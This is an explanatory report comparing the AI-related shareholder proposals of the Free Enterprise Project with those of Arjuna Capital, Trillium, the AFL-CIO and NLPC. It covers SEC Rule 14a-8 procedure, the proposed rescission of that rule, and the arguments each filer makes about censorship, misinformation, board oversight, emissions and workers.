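# The Free Enterprise Project's AI shareholder proposals compared with those of other investor campaigns

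## How does a shareholder proposal on AI work, and who files them?

A shareholder proposal is one shareholder's request to a company, which all its shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. In the United States, the company prints the request in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the meeting, and the board usually adds a reply. Most proposals concern corporate governance or the social and environmental effects of a company's business. In recent years, some have concerned artificial intelligence.

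The Free Enterprise Project (FEP), an arm of the conservative National Center for Public Policy Research, uses shareholder proposals to press companies about their AI work, mainly over the censorship of lawful speech. Among other investors, Arjuna Capital files proposals on misinformation produced by AI, Trillium Asset Management on board oversight of AI and data centre emissions, and the union federation AFL-CIO on workers and companies' openness about AI. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), also conservative, files proposals on privacy and the data companies use to train AI.

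AI proposals are still few, though counts differ. In *The 2026 Proxy Season*, Zepralka, Perry and colleagues at the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) counted 20 in 2026, up from 18 in 2025 and 12 in 2024. (The proxy season is the period, mostly in spring, when companies hold their annual meetings.) Another law firm's review, Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), reports 11 for 2026 and nine for 2025. The total depends largely on whether a proposal on a related subject, such as a cloud company's energy use, counts as an AI proposal.

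### From filing to ballot

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, governs when a company must print a shareholder's proposal. The rule's text, *Shareholder proposals*, requires a filer to have held at least $2,000 of the company's voting securities for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. A $2,000 stake held for three years is therefore enough to put a proposal to every voting shareholder, even at a company as large as Alphabet. Shareholders may not pool their holdings to reach a threshold. They must also promise to keep the shares until the meeting and offer times to talk with the company between 10 and 30 days after filing.

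Each filer may submit one proposal per meeting, of no more than 500 words including its supporting argument. The proposal must normally reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, so if that statement went out in mid-April, the deadline is in mid-December. If the company finds a procedural fault that the filer could fix, it has 14 days to notify the filer, who then has 14 days to respond.

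The company may print reasons for voting against the proposal. The rule sets no word limit for this reply, but the company must show it to the filer, normally at least 30 days before filing the final proxy statement. The company may also leave out the filer's name and offer to supply it on request. That makes it hard to tell who filed a proposal when several conservative groups file similar texts, so a proposal can be safely attributed to FEP only if the proxy statement or FEP itself names FEP as the filer.

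Many proposals never reach the ballot because the filer withdraws them, often in return for a commitment from the company. If a proposal goes ahead, the filer or a representative must present it at the meeting. If neither appears and the filer has no good cause, the company may refuse all of that filer's proposals for the next two calendar years.

The vote is usually advisory. State law may bar shareholders from giving the board binding orders, but the SEC presumes that a recommendation is proper, so filers "request" a report rather than demand one. A board may lawfully ignore even a majority vote, but most of the pressure on it comes from the next election of directors, when the same shareholders can vote against board members.

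A low vote can keep a subject off the ballot in later years. A company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as one included in its proxy materials in the past five years if the latest vote took place within the past three years and support was below a threshold. The threshold is 5% of votes cast if shareholders have voted on the subject once, 15% after two votes and 25% after three or more. The rule applies regardless of who filed the earlier proposal, so one group's poor result can block another group's proposal on the same subject.

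### Grounds for leaving a proposal out

A company may also exclude a proposal on any of 13 substantive grounds, including the low-vote test. The most important for AI proposals is "ordinary business", which covers the day-to-day running of the company. The lawyer Rinkerman notes in *AI Proxy Wars* that companies typically rely on this ground when they try to exclude AI proposals, as Apple did in 2023 against an AFL-CIO request for a report on its use of AI.

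The first of two things SEC staff consider under this heading is the proposal's subject. How a company trains a model or writes its content rules looks like routine management, but a proposal on a routine matter can survive if it raises a policy issue significant enough to go beyond day-to-day business. The SEC's *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14M* (February 2025) narrowed this exception. Staff had been willing to consider whether an issue mattered to society at large, but since then the issue has had to be significant for the particular company. This change may have hurt AI proposals less than others, since AI is plainly central to the business of the firms that build it. The record is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Hong's analysis for the advisory firm ISS, *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, found that the number of environmental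 and social proposals on ballots fell significantly in 2025, partly because of the bulletin, while the number related to AI did not drop.

Staff also consider whether a proposal micromanages the company by going into too much detail about decisions that managers should make. A request for a general report on AI risks is less likely to be judged micromanagement than one that prescribes a method, a set of measurements and a date. But staff's judgments can change. Proxy Preview's *2025 Update on SEC Rules for Shareholder Proposals* (2025) reports that staff in 2025 let companies leave out lobbying-disclosure proposals of a kind they had allowed since at least 2011.

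Two other grounds for exclusion matter when several campaigns target the same companies. A company may exclude a proposal it has already "substantially implemented", and boards often cite their published AI principles as evidence that they have. It may also exclude a proposal that substantially duplicates one it received earlier from someone else and will include in its proxy materials for the same meeting, so groups with similar proposals have a reason to file first.

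Until late 2025, SEC staff reviewed most of these disputes. A company that wanted to exclude a proposal sent staff a no-action request, asking them to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement against it for leaving the proposal out. The filer could respond, and staff then decided whether to grant the request. According to Gibson Dunn, they denied 89 of the 290 requests they ruled on in the 2025 season.

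On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop answering most companies' requests to exclude proposals for the 2025–26 season. They cited a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown and the large body of existing guidance, according to Zepralka and colleagues. A company still had to notify the SEC and the filer of its reasons for exclusion at least 80 days before filing its final proxy statement. If the company declared without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, staff replied by letter that they would not object, based solely on that declaration.

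SEC staff continued to review one kind of request, in which a company claimed that a proposal was not a proper subject for shareholders under state law. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had suggested in October 2025 that advisory proposals might fail this test in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. A win on that argument could have threatened nearly every shareholder proposal in the country, but no company tried it. Staff ended this exception on 14 August 2026, when they stopped answering all exclusion requests and issuing no-objection letters, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). Companies must still give notice when they exclude a proposal. A filer who thinks the exclusion is unlawful now has little recourse except to negotiate or sue, and a lawsuit costs far more than a $2,000 shareholding.

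### Whose votes count

The vote percentage a company announces after the meeting can be misleading because some of the largest AI companies have dual-class shares, where one class, usually held by the founders, carries more votes per share than the other. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' class carries ten votes a share. A founder can therefore own a modest part of the company's equity and still decide most votes alone.

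Analysts estimate the independent vote, which is the support among shareholders other than founders and insiders. If insiders cast a share *I* of all votes, and all of them vote against, then a proposal with overall support *F* has independent support of *F* / (1 − *I*). For example, if insiders cast 60% of the votes and a proposal receives 15% overall, its independent support is 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5%. Analysts have to estimate this figure because companies report only vote totals, not how each holder voted. The estimate depends on who counts as an insider and on the assumption that insiders side with the board.

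The rule on refiling makes no such correction. At the same imaginary company, a filer would need 12.5% of the independent vote to clear the 5% level, 37.5% to clear the 15% level and 62.5% to clear the 25% level. The filer could therefore win more than half of the independent vote and still lose the right to refile.

Much of the outside vote belongs to pension funds, asset managers and other institutions that own shares in hundreds or thousands of companies. Many of them buy research from proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote on each item, the two largest being ISS and Glass Lewis. Clients can vote otherwise, but a recommendation in favour can win a proposal far more votes than its filer could attract alone. AI proposals have seldom had this support recently. ISS backed only two in 2026, by Gibson Dunn's count.

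When SEC staff stopped reviewing most companies' exclusions of shareholder proposals, ISS warned that it might treat a poorly explained exclusion as a governance failure and, in rare cases, oppose directors over it. It ultimately opposed none. In a December 2025 executive order, the president accused proxy advisers such as ISS of advancing "radical politically-motivated agendas" and directed the SEC to review its rules for them.

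### The five filers

FEP began in 2007. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *About The Free Enterprise Project* describes it as the "premier opponent of the woke takeover of American corporate life", and lists lawsuits, voting recommendations and media campaigns as methods it uses alongside proposals. FEP's parent is a non-profit research foundation funded by donations, so FEP files as a small shareholder with a political programme and manages no money for clients. By May 2026 Steve Milloy had replaced Stefan Padfield, a former law professor, as FEP's executive director.

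NLPC is also a conservative non-profit that relies on donors. It presents itself as a watchdog on ethics in public life and holds shares so it can challenge companies from the inside. Its interests overlap with FEP's. Gibson Dunn names NLPC and FEP's parent as the primary filers of 2026 proposals that attacked companies' environmental commitments. NLPC also files many proposals on whether the board chair should be independent of management, an ordinary governance question.

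Arjuna Capital is an investment firm for individuals, families and institutions who want their investments to meet social and environmental standards. It became known for proposals on the pay gap between men and women. It generally argues that social harm eventually becomes a financial risk for shareholders.

Trillium Asset Management, founded in Boston in 1982, is an older and larger firm of the same type. It invests clients' money with environmental, social and governance (ESG) aims and treats talks with companies as part of managing the portfolio. It tends to negotiate with a company before and after filing a proposal, and a vote is only one of the outcomes it seeks.

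The AFL-CIO is the largest federation of trade unions in the United States, with 61 national and international member unions by Rinkerman's count. It has filed AI proposals through the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, which invest workers' retirement savings for union pension plans. The federation's wider aim is to protect the same workers in their jobs.

### The plan to rescind the rule

All five depend on Rule 14a-8, which the SEC published a plan to rescind on 16 September 2026. Federal law would then no longer require a company to print a qualifying shareholder's proposal. Instead, state law would decide whether it had to or, where the state allows, the company's own governing documents would. Filers would have little to rely on for now, since no state requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate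 Transparency*.

The SEC's main reason for proposing to rescind Rule 14a-8 is legal. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, Atkins (2026) argues that Congress never gave the agency authority to decide which matters are proper for a shareholder vote, and that this is for the states to decide. On this view, raising ownership thresholds or defining ordinary business more clearly would not fix the problem, because a federal agency would still be ruling on state corporate law. The SEC also gives policy reasons, including that a federal rule has discouraged states from writing their own. Atkins denies wanting to silence shareholders and expects states to compete for companies by offering sensible frameworks.

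A second proposed change would affect filers who bypass the shareholder proposal rule. A shareholder can raise an item at the meeting under the company's bylaws and send out separate proxy materials to collect votes for it. Trillium threatened to do this in early 2026 when the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club excluded its proposal on emissions, and the company resumed negotiations in response. At present, if such a filer gives timely notice and solicits holders of enough shares, the company may not use its discretion to vote other shareholders' proxies against the item. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) explains how an amendment to Rule 14a-4(c) would remove that restriction. The company would have to describe the item briefly, state how it intends to vote, refer to this on the proxy card and provide a box for shareholders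 who object. It could then vote the proxies of shareholders who left the box blank as it chose.

Opponents also dispute the SEC's calculations. In *Lobby Day*, the shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026) objects that the agency estimates savings of about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit. He cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% abnormal return on the company's shares. That is a fair reply to an estimate that counts only costs, but it only weakly supports AI proposals, because they ask for different things and Zepralka and colleagues found none that had won a majority.

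The public comment period closed on 20 November 2026. As of 1 December, the plan was still a proposal and Rule 14a-8 remained in force. However, McRitchie warned that the SEC could hold its final vote before the 2027 season.

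## What has the Free Enterprise Project asked of AI companies, and why?

AI makes up a small part of FEP's work. The only AI proposal that clearly bears its name is the "European Security Program Censorship Risk Audit", which Microsoft's shareholders voted on in December 2025. FEP usually files on other subjects. In one week of spring 2024 it took proposals to eight annual meetings, including those of IBM and Coca-Cola. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Corporations in the Crosshairs* (2024) lists diversity policies, human rights and emissions commitments among the subjects. FEP went to six more meetings the following week, according to *Conservative Shareholders Denounce DEI, Decarbonization and Disarmament* (2024). At American Express's meeting, it asked whether the company flagged customers' purchases at gun shops. Even at Amazon, a large AI developer, FEP's 2024 proposal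 was about political positions and donations, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research.

### The request to Microsoft

Microsoft (2025) announced the European Security Program on 4 June 2025 as an addition to the confidential security information it already shares with governments. The programme is free to all 27 EU member states, the UK and several other European governments. Governments that join receive intelligence on state-backed hackers and criminal networks, briefings on foreign influence operations, and early notice of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft uses AI to analyse threats and tailor the intelligence to each country. It also placed investigators at the European Cybercrime Centre of Europol, the EU's police agency, and renewed a partnership with the CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit that helps other non-profits defend themselves against cyberattacks.

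FEP filed its proposal that summer. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) lists it as Proposal 5, under the name of FEP's parent. FEP asked the board to evaluate the European Security Program (ESP) and publish a report within a year "assessing the risk of Microsoft's ESP being utilized for censorship of legitimate speech". The report could omit confidential information and had to be produced at reasonable cost. Although the proposal's title includes the word "audit", FEP did not ask for an outside auditor. It also did not ask Microsoft to end the programme or drop a partner.

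The proposal does not define "legitimate speech", which matters because some speech that is lawful in the United States, such as Holocaust denial, is a crime in Germany. If Microsoft judged the programme by European law, it could conclude that there was no censorship, even if FEP would see a good deal of it. FEP's publicity refers to expression that the US Constitution would protect, which suggests that FEP had the American standard in mind.

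### From cybersecurity to censorship

In the National Center for Public Policy Research's *European Security Program Censorship Risk Audit* (2025), FEP points out that two Microsoft partners, Europol's cybercrime centre and the CyberPeace Institute, describe combating "online hate speech" and "harmful content" as part of their missions. FEP considers these terms so vague that officials could use them to restrict speech that American law protects. It argues that if Microsoft supplies AI and intelligence to such bodies, they could use its help to suppress lawful speech.

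FEP quotes a commentary on Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 and the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 as evidence that European governments suppress speech. According to the commentary, both laws criminalised vaguely defined "misinformation". This is wrong about the German act, which required large platforms to remove content that German criminal law already prohibited. A separate concern is that the act could have encouraged platforms to remove lawful posts to avoid fines.

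In the proposal, FEP calls the spread of AI an "exacerbating factor" in public fears of state censorship but does not explain how AI makes censorship worse. Bennett Nuss, an FEP associate, came closer to an explanation in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Shareholders Raise Censorship Concerns About Microsoft’s European Entanglements* (2025), where he warned of the "automatic curtailment of human expression" by programs that AI developers create and license. The worry is presumably that software can search and filter far more speech than human officials could read.

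The First Amendment does not bind European governments, so FEP must also argue that European censorship could affect Americans. It claims that Microsoft could help the EU "export its censorship back to the United States". In its publicity, though not in the proposal, it connects this claim to the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how online platforms must deal with illegal content and other risks. It cites a warning from Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, that the act "could cripple free speech even in America". A social network that applies one set of rules worldwide might, for example, remove an American's post to satisfy European regulators. However, Microsoft's programme gives governments security intelligence and does not host posts.

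The last part of FEP's argument is financial. It notes that critics predicted losses in the tens of billions of dollars after reports that technology companies had given US intelligence agencies access to users' communications. It also notes that Facebook lost about $134 billion in market value over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Both scandals were about privacy, and FEP warns here of "another data breach scandal", which is a different risk from censorship. FEP's footnote for the Facebook figure cites a CBS News article about the company's share price recovering the whole $134 billion.

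FEP also accuses Microsoft of a double standard because it apparently barred US police departments from using its generative AI for facial recognition, yet offers AI to foreign authorities for free. This may trouble some shareholders, but it doesn't directly concern speech.

### Does the programme touch speech at all?

The argument is weakest where it moves from the partners' aims to the programme itself. FEP describes the programme as "expanding cybercrime reporting" by putting "AI at the center", but the two phrases come from different passages of the announcement. The "reporting" consists of Microsoft sharing intelligence about the infrastructure that cybercriminals use, and doesn't involve anyone reporting posts. The announcement puts AI at the centre of Microsoft's cybersecurity work. Padfield, then FEP's director, put it at the centre of European efforts against "hate speech" and "harmful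 content" in a statement for the annual meeting, which appears in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Microsoft Shareholders Push for Stricter Oversight of European Security Program*.

The evidence about Europol has a similar gap. FEP cites a Europol press release on a "referral action" against online hate speech, in which police forces collect links to potentially criminal content and pass them to the authorities and the platforms. What appears to be the same action gathered 6,350 links, according to heise online's *Largest Europol action against hate speech to date reports over 6000 links*. It was meant to combat terrorism and mainly targeted incitement to hatred against ethnic or religious groups. Platforms were to check whether the material broke their terms of service. This gives FEP's concern some support, because a police referral can lead a platform to delete a post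 that no court has found illegal.

But Microsoft's investigators work with a different part of Europol from the Internet Referral Unit. Europol reported that the unit carried out a similar action in November 2025. Riehle's *Europol Coordinates Largest Action Against Audio-Based Terrorist Propaganda* links to the unit's page under the agency's counter-terrorism centre, not its cybercrime centre. FEP offers no evidence that Microsoft's intelligence or AI has any role in these referrals.

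The CyberPeace Institute is a somewhat better example, because the page FEP cites is about the connection between cyberattacks and disinformation, but Microsoft's renewed support is for protecting non-profits and tracing the origins of ransomware. Although the board later described the partnership as "not strictly part of the ESP", the June announcement lists it among Microsoft's investments under the programme, so FEP had good reason to include it.

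FEP has acknowledged that it lacks proof. In *Microsoft’s Censorship Denials Just Raise More Questions*, Padfield (2025) wrote that none of his evidence "proves that the company's European programs are censorious". He argued that Microsoft's record still justified scrutiny. He cited ratings of ideological bias by Alliance Defending Freedom and the 1792 Exchange, another conservative group, but those ratings concern Microsoft's conduct in general. He also cited House Judiciary Committee subpoenas about companies' possible involvement in foreign censorship of Americans. Subpoenas demand evidence but are not findings, and the news story FEP cites on the inquiry is from March 2025, almost three months before the programme began.

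Padfield has a reasonable answer to part of this. Shareholders cannot see inside the programme, and a report is meant to give them information they lack. A filer who asks for a risk assessment need not show that harm has already occurred. But Padfield also argues for more disclosure because there is no evidence that the fears are unfounded, and a shareholder could make the same argument about almost any partnership between a company and a government. Some sign that this programme affects speech would have made the case much stronger.

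Microsoft's announcement contains such a sign, which FEP does not cite. Under the programme, Microsoft briefs governments on foreign influence operations, including the "tactics, narratives, and digital platforms" that state-affiliated actors use. A narrative is speech, and people with no connection to a foreign state may sincerely repeat it. If Microsoft told a government that Russia was promoting a particular claim about the war in Ukraine, officials might press platforms to remove that claim, whoever made it. Microsoft does not describe any such use of the briefings, but a report could usefully examine whether they cover ordinary users' posts and whether Microsoft limits what governments may do with them.

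The announcement also mentions an automated system that sends legal notices to hosting providers to get malicious domains removed faster. Microsoft aims it at cybercrime, but such a system could get a lawful website taken down by mistake. FEP does not mention this either.

### Proposals on bias in generative AI

FEP's proposal concerns what governments might do with Microsoft's help. Other conservative filers have submitted proposals about the companies' own rules for what their AI products may produce. Alphabet's shareholders voted on one in 2025 (Proposal 10), and Microsoft's voted on another that December (Proposal 6). Both request a report on how the company oversees the risks of generative AI "bias against religion (including religious views) or political views", and on whether such discrimination could affect people's exercise of constitutionally protected civil rights.

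FEP did not file the Microsoft proposal. Microsoft names the filer as Ridgeline Research, acting for the American Conservative Values ETF, an exchange-traded fund. It is less clear who filed the Alphabet proposal. *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI at Google Inc*, an entry in the database of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, describes the filer only as a "shareholder". Long passages of the two proposals match, which suggests a common draft but does not identify who filed the earlier Alphabet proposal. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anti-ESG Shareholder Proposals in 2023* (2023) calls the National Center the "main player" among anti-ESG filers, but notes that its principals and like-minded supporters also file on their own.

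In both texts, the filers treat policies against "misinformation" and "hate speech" as a risk. To enforce them, a company has to decide what is true, even when the evidence is incomplete or experts disagree, and when criticism of a group becomes hatred. The filers believe that companies make these decisions subjectively and then use the policies to avoid accountability. Their examples are Covid-19, women's sports and abortion at Alphabet, and public health, religion, sexuality and bioethics at Microsoft.

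The filers think the stakes are higher with generative AI than with social media because so many people will get their information through it. If a social network deletes a post, the author can still publish elsewhere, but an AI model that refuses to explain a view, or always presents it unfavourably, may keep a user from encountering it at all. The filers also see growing pressure for restrictions, citing the EU's Digital Services Act, similar laws elsewhere, and the World Economic Forum's ranking of misinformation and disinformation as the top short-term global risk. In the Alphabet text, they even count an earlier shareholder request for a report on AI misinformation, the kind of proposal that Arjuna Capital files, among the calls for more censorship.

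The Microsoft text deals with speech much more directly than FEP's own proposal does. It quotes a company rule that stops Microsoft's AI from generating content that "insults, targets, or excludes individuals or groups" on grounds such as gender identity or sexual orientation. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, could plausibly apply that rule to a request for help with a sermon on traditional marriage.

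The two texts offer less evidence of actual bias. Both cite Google's Gemini producing images of Black founding fathers, which embarrassed Google but concerned what the model generated, not an opinion it refused to express. The Microsoft filer also cites Copilot's refusal to answer questions about elections, but refusing to discuss elections at all need not favour one side. Neither filer reports a systematic test of how a model treats opposing views.

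The reference to constitutional rights also needs qualification, because the First Amendment restricts government, and a private company does not violate it merely by limiting what its model will write. The constitutional argument is stronger where a government pressures the company to impose the limit. FEP sees a danger of such pressure in Microsoft's European work.

### FEP's advice on other proposals

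On the day of Microsoft's 2025 meeting, FEP urged shareholders to vote for Proposal 6 and for Proposal 7, the National Legal and Policy Center's request about the data Microsoft uses to train AI. It recommended voting against Proposals 9 and 10. The National Center for Public Policy Research gave no reasons in its announcement and referred readers to ProxyNavigator, FEP's voting guide. FEP's support for Proposal 6 fits its own complaint about censorship. It probably opposed Proposal 10, which concerned Microsoft's AI tools for oil and gas production, because it regularly opposes climate commitments.

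Proposal 9 is harder to reconcile with FEP's own request. It concerned Microsoft's human rights due diligence, the checks a company makes to avoid contributing to abuses. PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation* records that the proposal's filers raised the company's possible complicity in crimes in Gaza. Microsoft's shareholders will vote on the subject again on 8 December 2026. The new proposal asks Microsoft to evaluate whether customers, such as military bodies, misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). FEP had asked a similar question about European governments and speech.

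FEP's announcement also contained no advice on Proposal 8, which concerned Microsoft data centres in countries with serious human rights problems. The proposal's filer described Saudi Arabia's control of the internet and its prosecution of people for what they do online. These are clearer examples of state censorship than anything FEP cited about the European Security Program.

### The H-1B proposal at Meta

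A 2026 proposal at Meta, an AI developer, asks for a report on the risks of discrimination against American workers through overuse of H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners temporarily. PRI's *Anti-American Discrimination Audit at Meta* does not name the filer, so it does not show whether the proposal is FEP's. The filer claims that Meta secured approval for 6,294 H-1B applications in 2025, and notes that the company paid more than $14 million to settle a federal discrimination case in 2021. The filer mentions AI only by quoting a LinkedIn post about whether to worry that China "dominates" Meta's superintelligence team, and makes no request about how Meta builds or uses AI.

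## What do the other four campaigns ask for, and what danger do they see?

Arjuna Capital, Trillium, the AFL-CIO and NLPC have each filed more AI proposals than FEP. Most of these proposals ask for a report, though Trillium and the AFL-CIO have also asked companies to change how their boards oversee AI. None of the requests would stop a company from developing or selling an AI product.

### Arjuna Capital and AI falsehoods

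Arjuna's proposals concern misinformation (false information, whatever the intent) and disinformation (false information spread to deceive). Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*, reports that Arjuna led proposals on the subject at Microsoft in December 2023 and at Meta and Alphabet the following spring. Its partners were Azzad Asset Management, the campaign group Ekō and Open MIC, a non-profit that runs shareholder campaigns at technology companies. Arjuna, Ekō and Open MIC filed again at Microsoft in July 2024, according to Open MIC.

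The filers asked each company for an annual report on its role in spreading AI-generated falsehoods. The report would assess the risks to the company and to "public welfare", and set out what the company plans to do about the harm and how it will measure success. This is a request for disclosure, but a company could hardly answer it in full without a plan to act.

The filers worry most about harm to voters. In the Microsoft text (PRI's *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*), they warned that generative AI could manipulate public opinion and sway elections, with a US presidential election due in 2024. In the Alphabet text (PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*), they added that AI makes believable falsehoods far cheaper to produce and that advertising tools could aim them at particular voters.

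The risk to shareholders comes mainly from lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. The filers cite legal experts who doubt that this protection covers text written by a company's own AI. If the experts are right, someone falsely accused of a crime by a chatbot could sue the company much as they might sue a newspaper.

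The filers give stronger evidence that AI systems make errors than that they endanger elections. They cite a study in which Google's PaLM chat system invented information 27% of the time, which shows that the system was unreliable but not that its mistakes changed anyone's vote. They rely mostly on forecasts for the political danger, such as the consultancy Eurasia Group's ranking of generative AI as the world's third-highest political risk.

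In 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on another misinformation proposal, filed by the Canadian firm Vancity Investment Management (Alphabet, 2026). Vancity wanted an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do, including ways to "detect and eliminate false information and prevent its elevation and dissemination". This calls for content moderation more directly than anything in Arjuna's requests.

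### Two opposite fears about moderation

Arjuna and the conservative filers of the proposals on AI bias both want a report on risk, but they disagree about what the risk is. Arjuna fears that companies let too many falsehoods through, while the conservative filers fear that companies suppress lawful opinions in the name of stopping falsehoods. A safeguard that Arjuna would welcome could therefore worry the conservative filers.

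On Alphabet's 2026 ballot, Vancity wanted more done to eliminate false information, while FEP's parent requested a report on the lack of "viewpoint diversity" among Alphabet's leaders. FEP's parent cited, as a warning sign, testimony that Sundar Pichai, now the chief executive, had suggested after the 2016 election that machine learning could help combat misinformation among voters. In a separate proposal, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected to any role for the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, in YouTube's policies on hate speech.

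Any system that screens for falsehoods misses some false statements and blocks some true or debatable ones. Stricter screening usually misses fewer falsehoods but blocks more legitimate speech. Arjuna asks companies to measure how well they reduce the harm from falsehoods, and a company could report success on that measure while blocking much legitimate speech. A report that gave both error rates would be useful to both camps, but neither camp's request requires one.

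Vancity and FEP's parent have more in common when an AI model makes something up. Both cite what appears to be the same lawsuit, in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck accuses Google's AI of spreading false claims about him. Google doesn't have to take sides in a political argument to prevent a model from inventing accusations.

False claims are harder to deal with when a user asks for them. Vancity cites a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, in which Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro produced false claims every time testers requested them. To improve on that result, Google would have to make the tool refuse some requests, and someone would have to decide which claims are false. The conservative filers' concern about subjective judgements is strongest here, and Arjuna's proposals do not address it.

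### Trillium: from algorithms to emissions

Trillium raised the subject at Alphabet before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known. In 2022 and 2023 it asked the company to disclose more about its algorithms, including their ad targeting, error rates and effects on users' speech, according to *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cavé, Hearon and O’Brien, 2024). The information on speech might have interested conservative shareholders too. Trillium argued in 2023 that fairness, accountability and transparency in AI were central to its "utility and safety to society", as quoted in Intelligize's *AI Safety at Corporations a Concern for Biden, Shareholders*.

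In 2024 Trillium shifted from asking for disclosure to asking for a change in governance. With Mercy Investment Services, a faith-based investor, it asked Alphabet's board to amend the charter of its Audit and Compliance Committee. The amended charter would make the committee responsible for overseeing the company's AI activities and ensuring that managers fully carried out its AI Principles, the ethical commitments Alphabet first published in 2018.

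Trillium's main worry was that commercial pressure would override those principles. Trillium Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024), which urged other shareholders to vote in favour, pointed to rushed product launches and the trouble over Gemini's images. It noted that Microsoft had already written responsible AI into a board committee's charter. It also argued that a named committee would give shareholders particular directors to vote against or sue if things went wrong, and suggested that the board might be resisting for that reason.

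This is a sensible argument for clear responsibility, but Trillium overstated how little oversight Alphabet had. It listed three forms of oversight that ISS considers acceptable, including a director with AI expertise, and said Alphabet appeared to have none. Alphabet's board included its two co-founders and John Hennessy, a distinguished computer scientist. Trillium was also vague about the harm, citing everything from damage to "working Americans" to threats to national security. The charter amendment would have required the committee to oversee AI without specifying which risks to look for.

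The similar proposal on Alphabet's 2026 ballot came from the Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE), not Trillium. The proxy statement lists SHARE as lead filer, acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. It does not name the co-filers, but a SHARE press release (2026) identifies Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension as SHARE's partners and does not mention Trillium.

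SHARE's case also rested on Alphabet's removal of civil and human rights from its board committees' charters in October 2025. In 2024, before that change, Trillium could argue that it made sense to add AI to the committee's duties because the committee already oversaw privacy, security and human rights. Because of the change, SHARE focused on AI's risks to the human rights of users and others, which it said no committee was now clearly responsible for monitoring.

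Trillium's own 2026 proposal at Alphabet asked for a report on how the company would meet its climate commitments despite the "massively growing energy demand" from AI and data centres. Boardroom Alpha names Trillium's ESG Global Equity Fund as the lead filer. According to the proposal's text in PRI's *Enhanced Disclosure of Climate Transition Plans*, Alphabet aims to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030, but they had risen 51% by 2024. If the two figures cover the same emissions, the company would have to cut its 2024 total by about two-thirds in six years.

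Trillium asked what Alphabet would do if its plans fell short. It suggested that Alphabet stress-test its strategy and estimate how much carbon it would need to remove from the air. Trillium argued that climate change could erase trillions of dollars from the world economy and so reduce returns for investors who own shares in many companies. By this reasoning, Alphabet's emissions can hurt its shareholders through their other investments even if the emissions cost Alphabet nothing. FEP's financial argument was narrower and concerned only losses at Microsoft.

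### The AFL-CIO and workers

The AFL-CIO filed six AI proposals for the 2024 season, more than any other investor, according to Cavé and colleagues. It asked Apple, Netflix, Disney, Comcast and Warner Bros. Discovery to report on how they used AI and on any ethical guidelines they had adopted. It also asked Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery to report on the board's role in overseeing AI. At Amazon it went further, asking for a new board committee on the human rights risks of AI.

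The federation's choice of entertainment companies reflected its membership. Its affiliates include unions of screenwriters, stage actors and musicians, TVNewsCheck reported. Hollywood's writers and performers had gone on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The federation announced the campaign as a response to "the AI dehumanization of the American workforce".

It named several dangers to workers. In the Apple text, printed in PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*, it warned that AI could bias personnel decisions and that automation could lead to mass layoffs and the closing of whole facilities. It also objected to companies training AI on copyrighted works, or on performers' voices and likenesses, without "transparency, consent and compensation", and said AI should not replace the creative work of professional writers. It also mentioned some harms to the public, including invasions of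 privacy and faked media in elections, which overlap with Arjuna's concerns.

The request was much milder than this argument. A company could have satisfied it by publishing guidelines that allowed everything the federation opposed, or by reporting that it had no guidelines. Even so, disclosure could help unions bargain with a studio, because they would know more about its plans. In the Netflix proposal, which PRI's *AI Transparency Report at NETFLIX, INC* reproduces, the federation also made the financial argument that ethical guidelines might help the company avoid strikes and lawsuits over AI. Brandon Rees, who works on corporate policy at the federation, told CIO Dive that AI could also improve workers' lives.

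The AFL-CIO has been less prominent in AI proposals since then. Each year it publishes a list of "key votes", proposals it wants investors to support, whoever filed them. Its survey of the 2025 votes (AFL-CIO, 2026) includes one AI proposal among 22 items, a request for a human rights assessment of Lyft's use of AI. According to PRI, that assessment would have looked for harm to Lyft's drivers and passengers. Neither source names the proposal's filer. In October 2025 the federation also published *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of principles that would give workers a say in developing AI and in negotiating protections from it.

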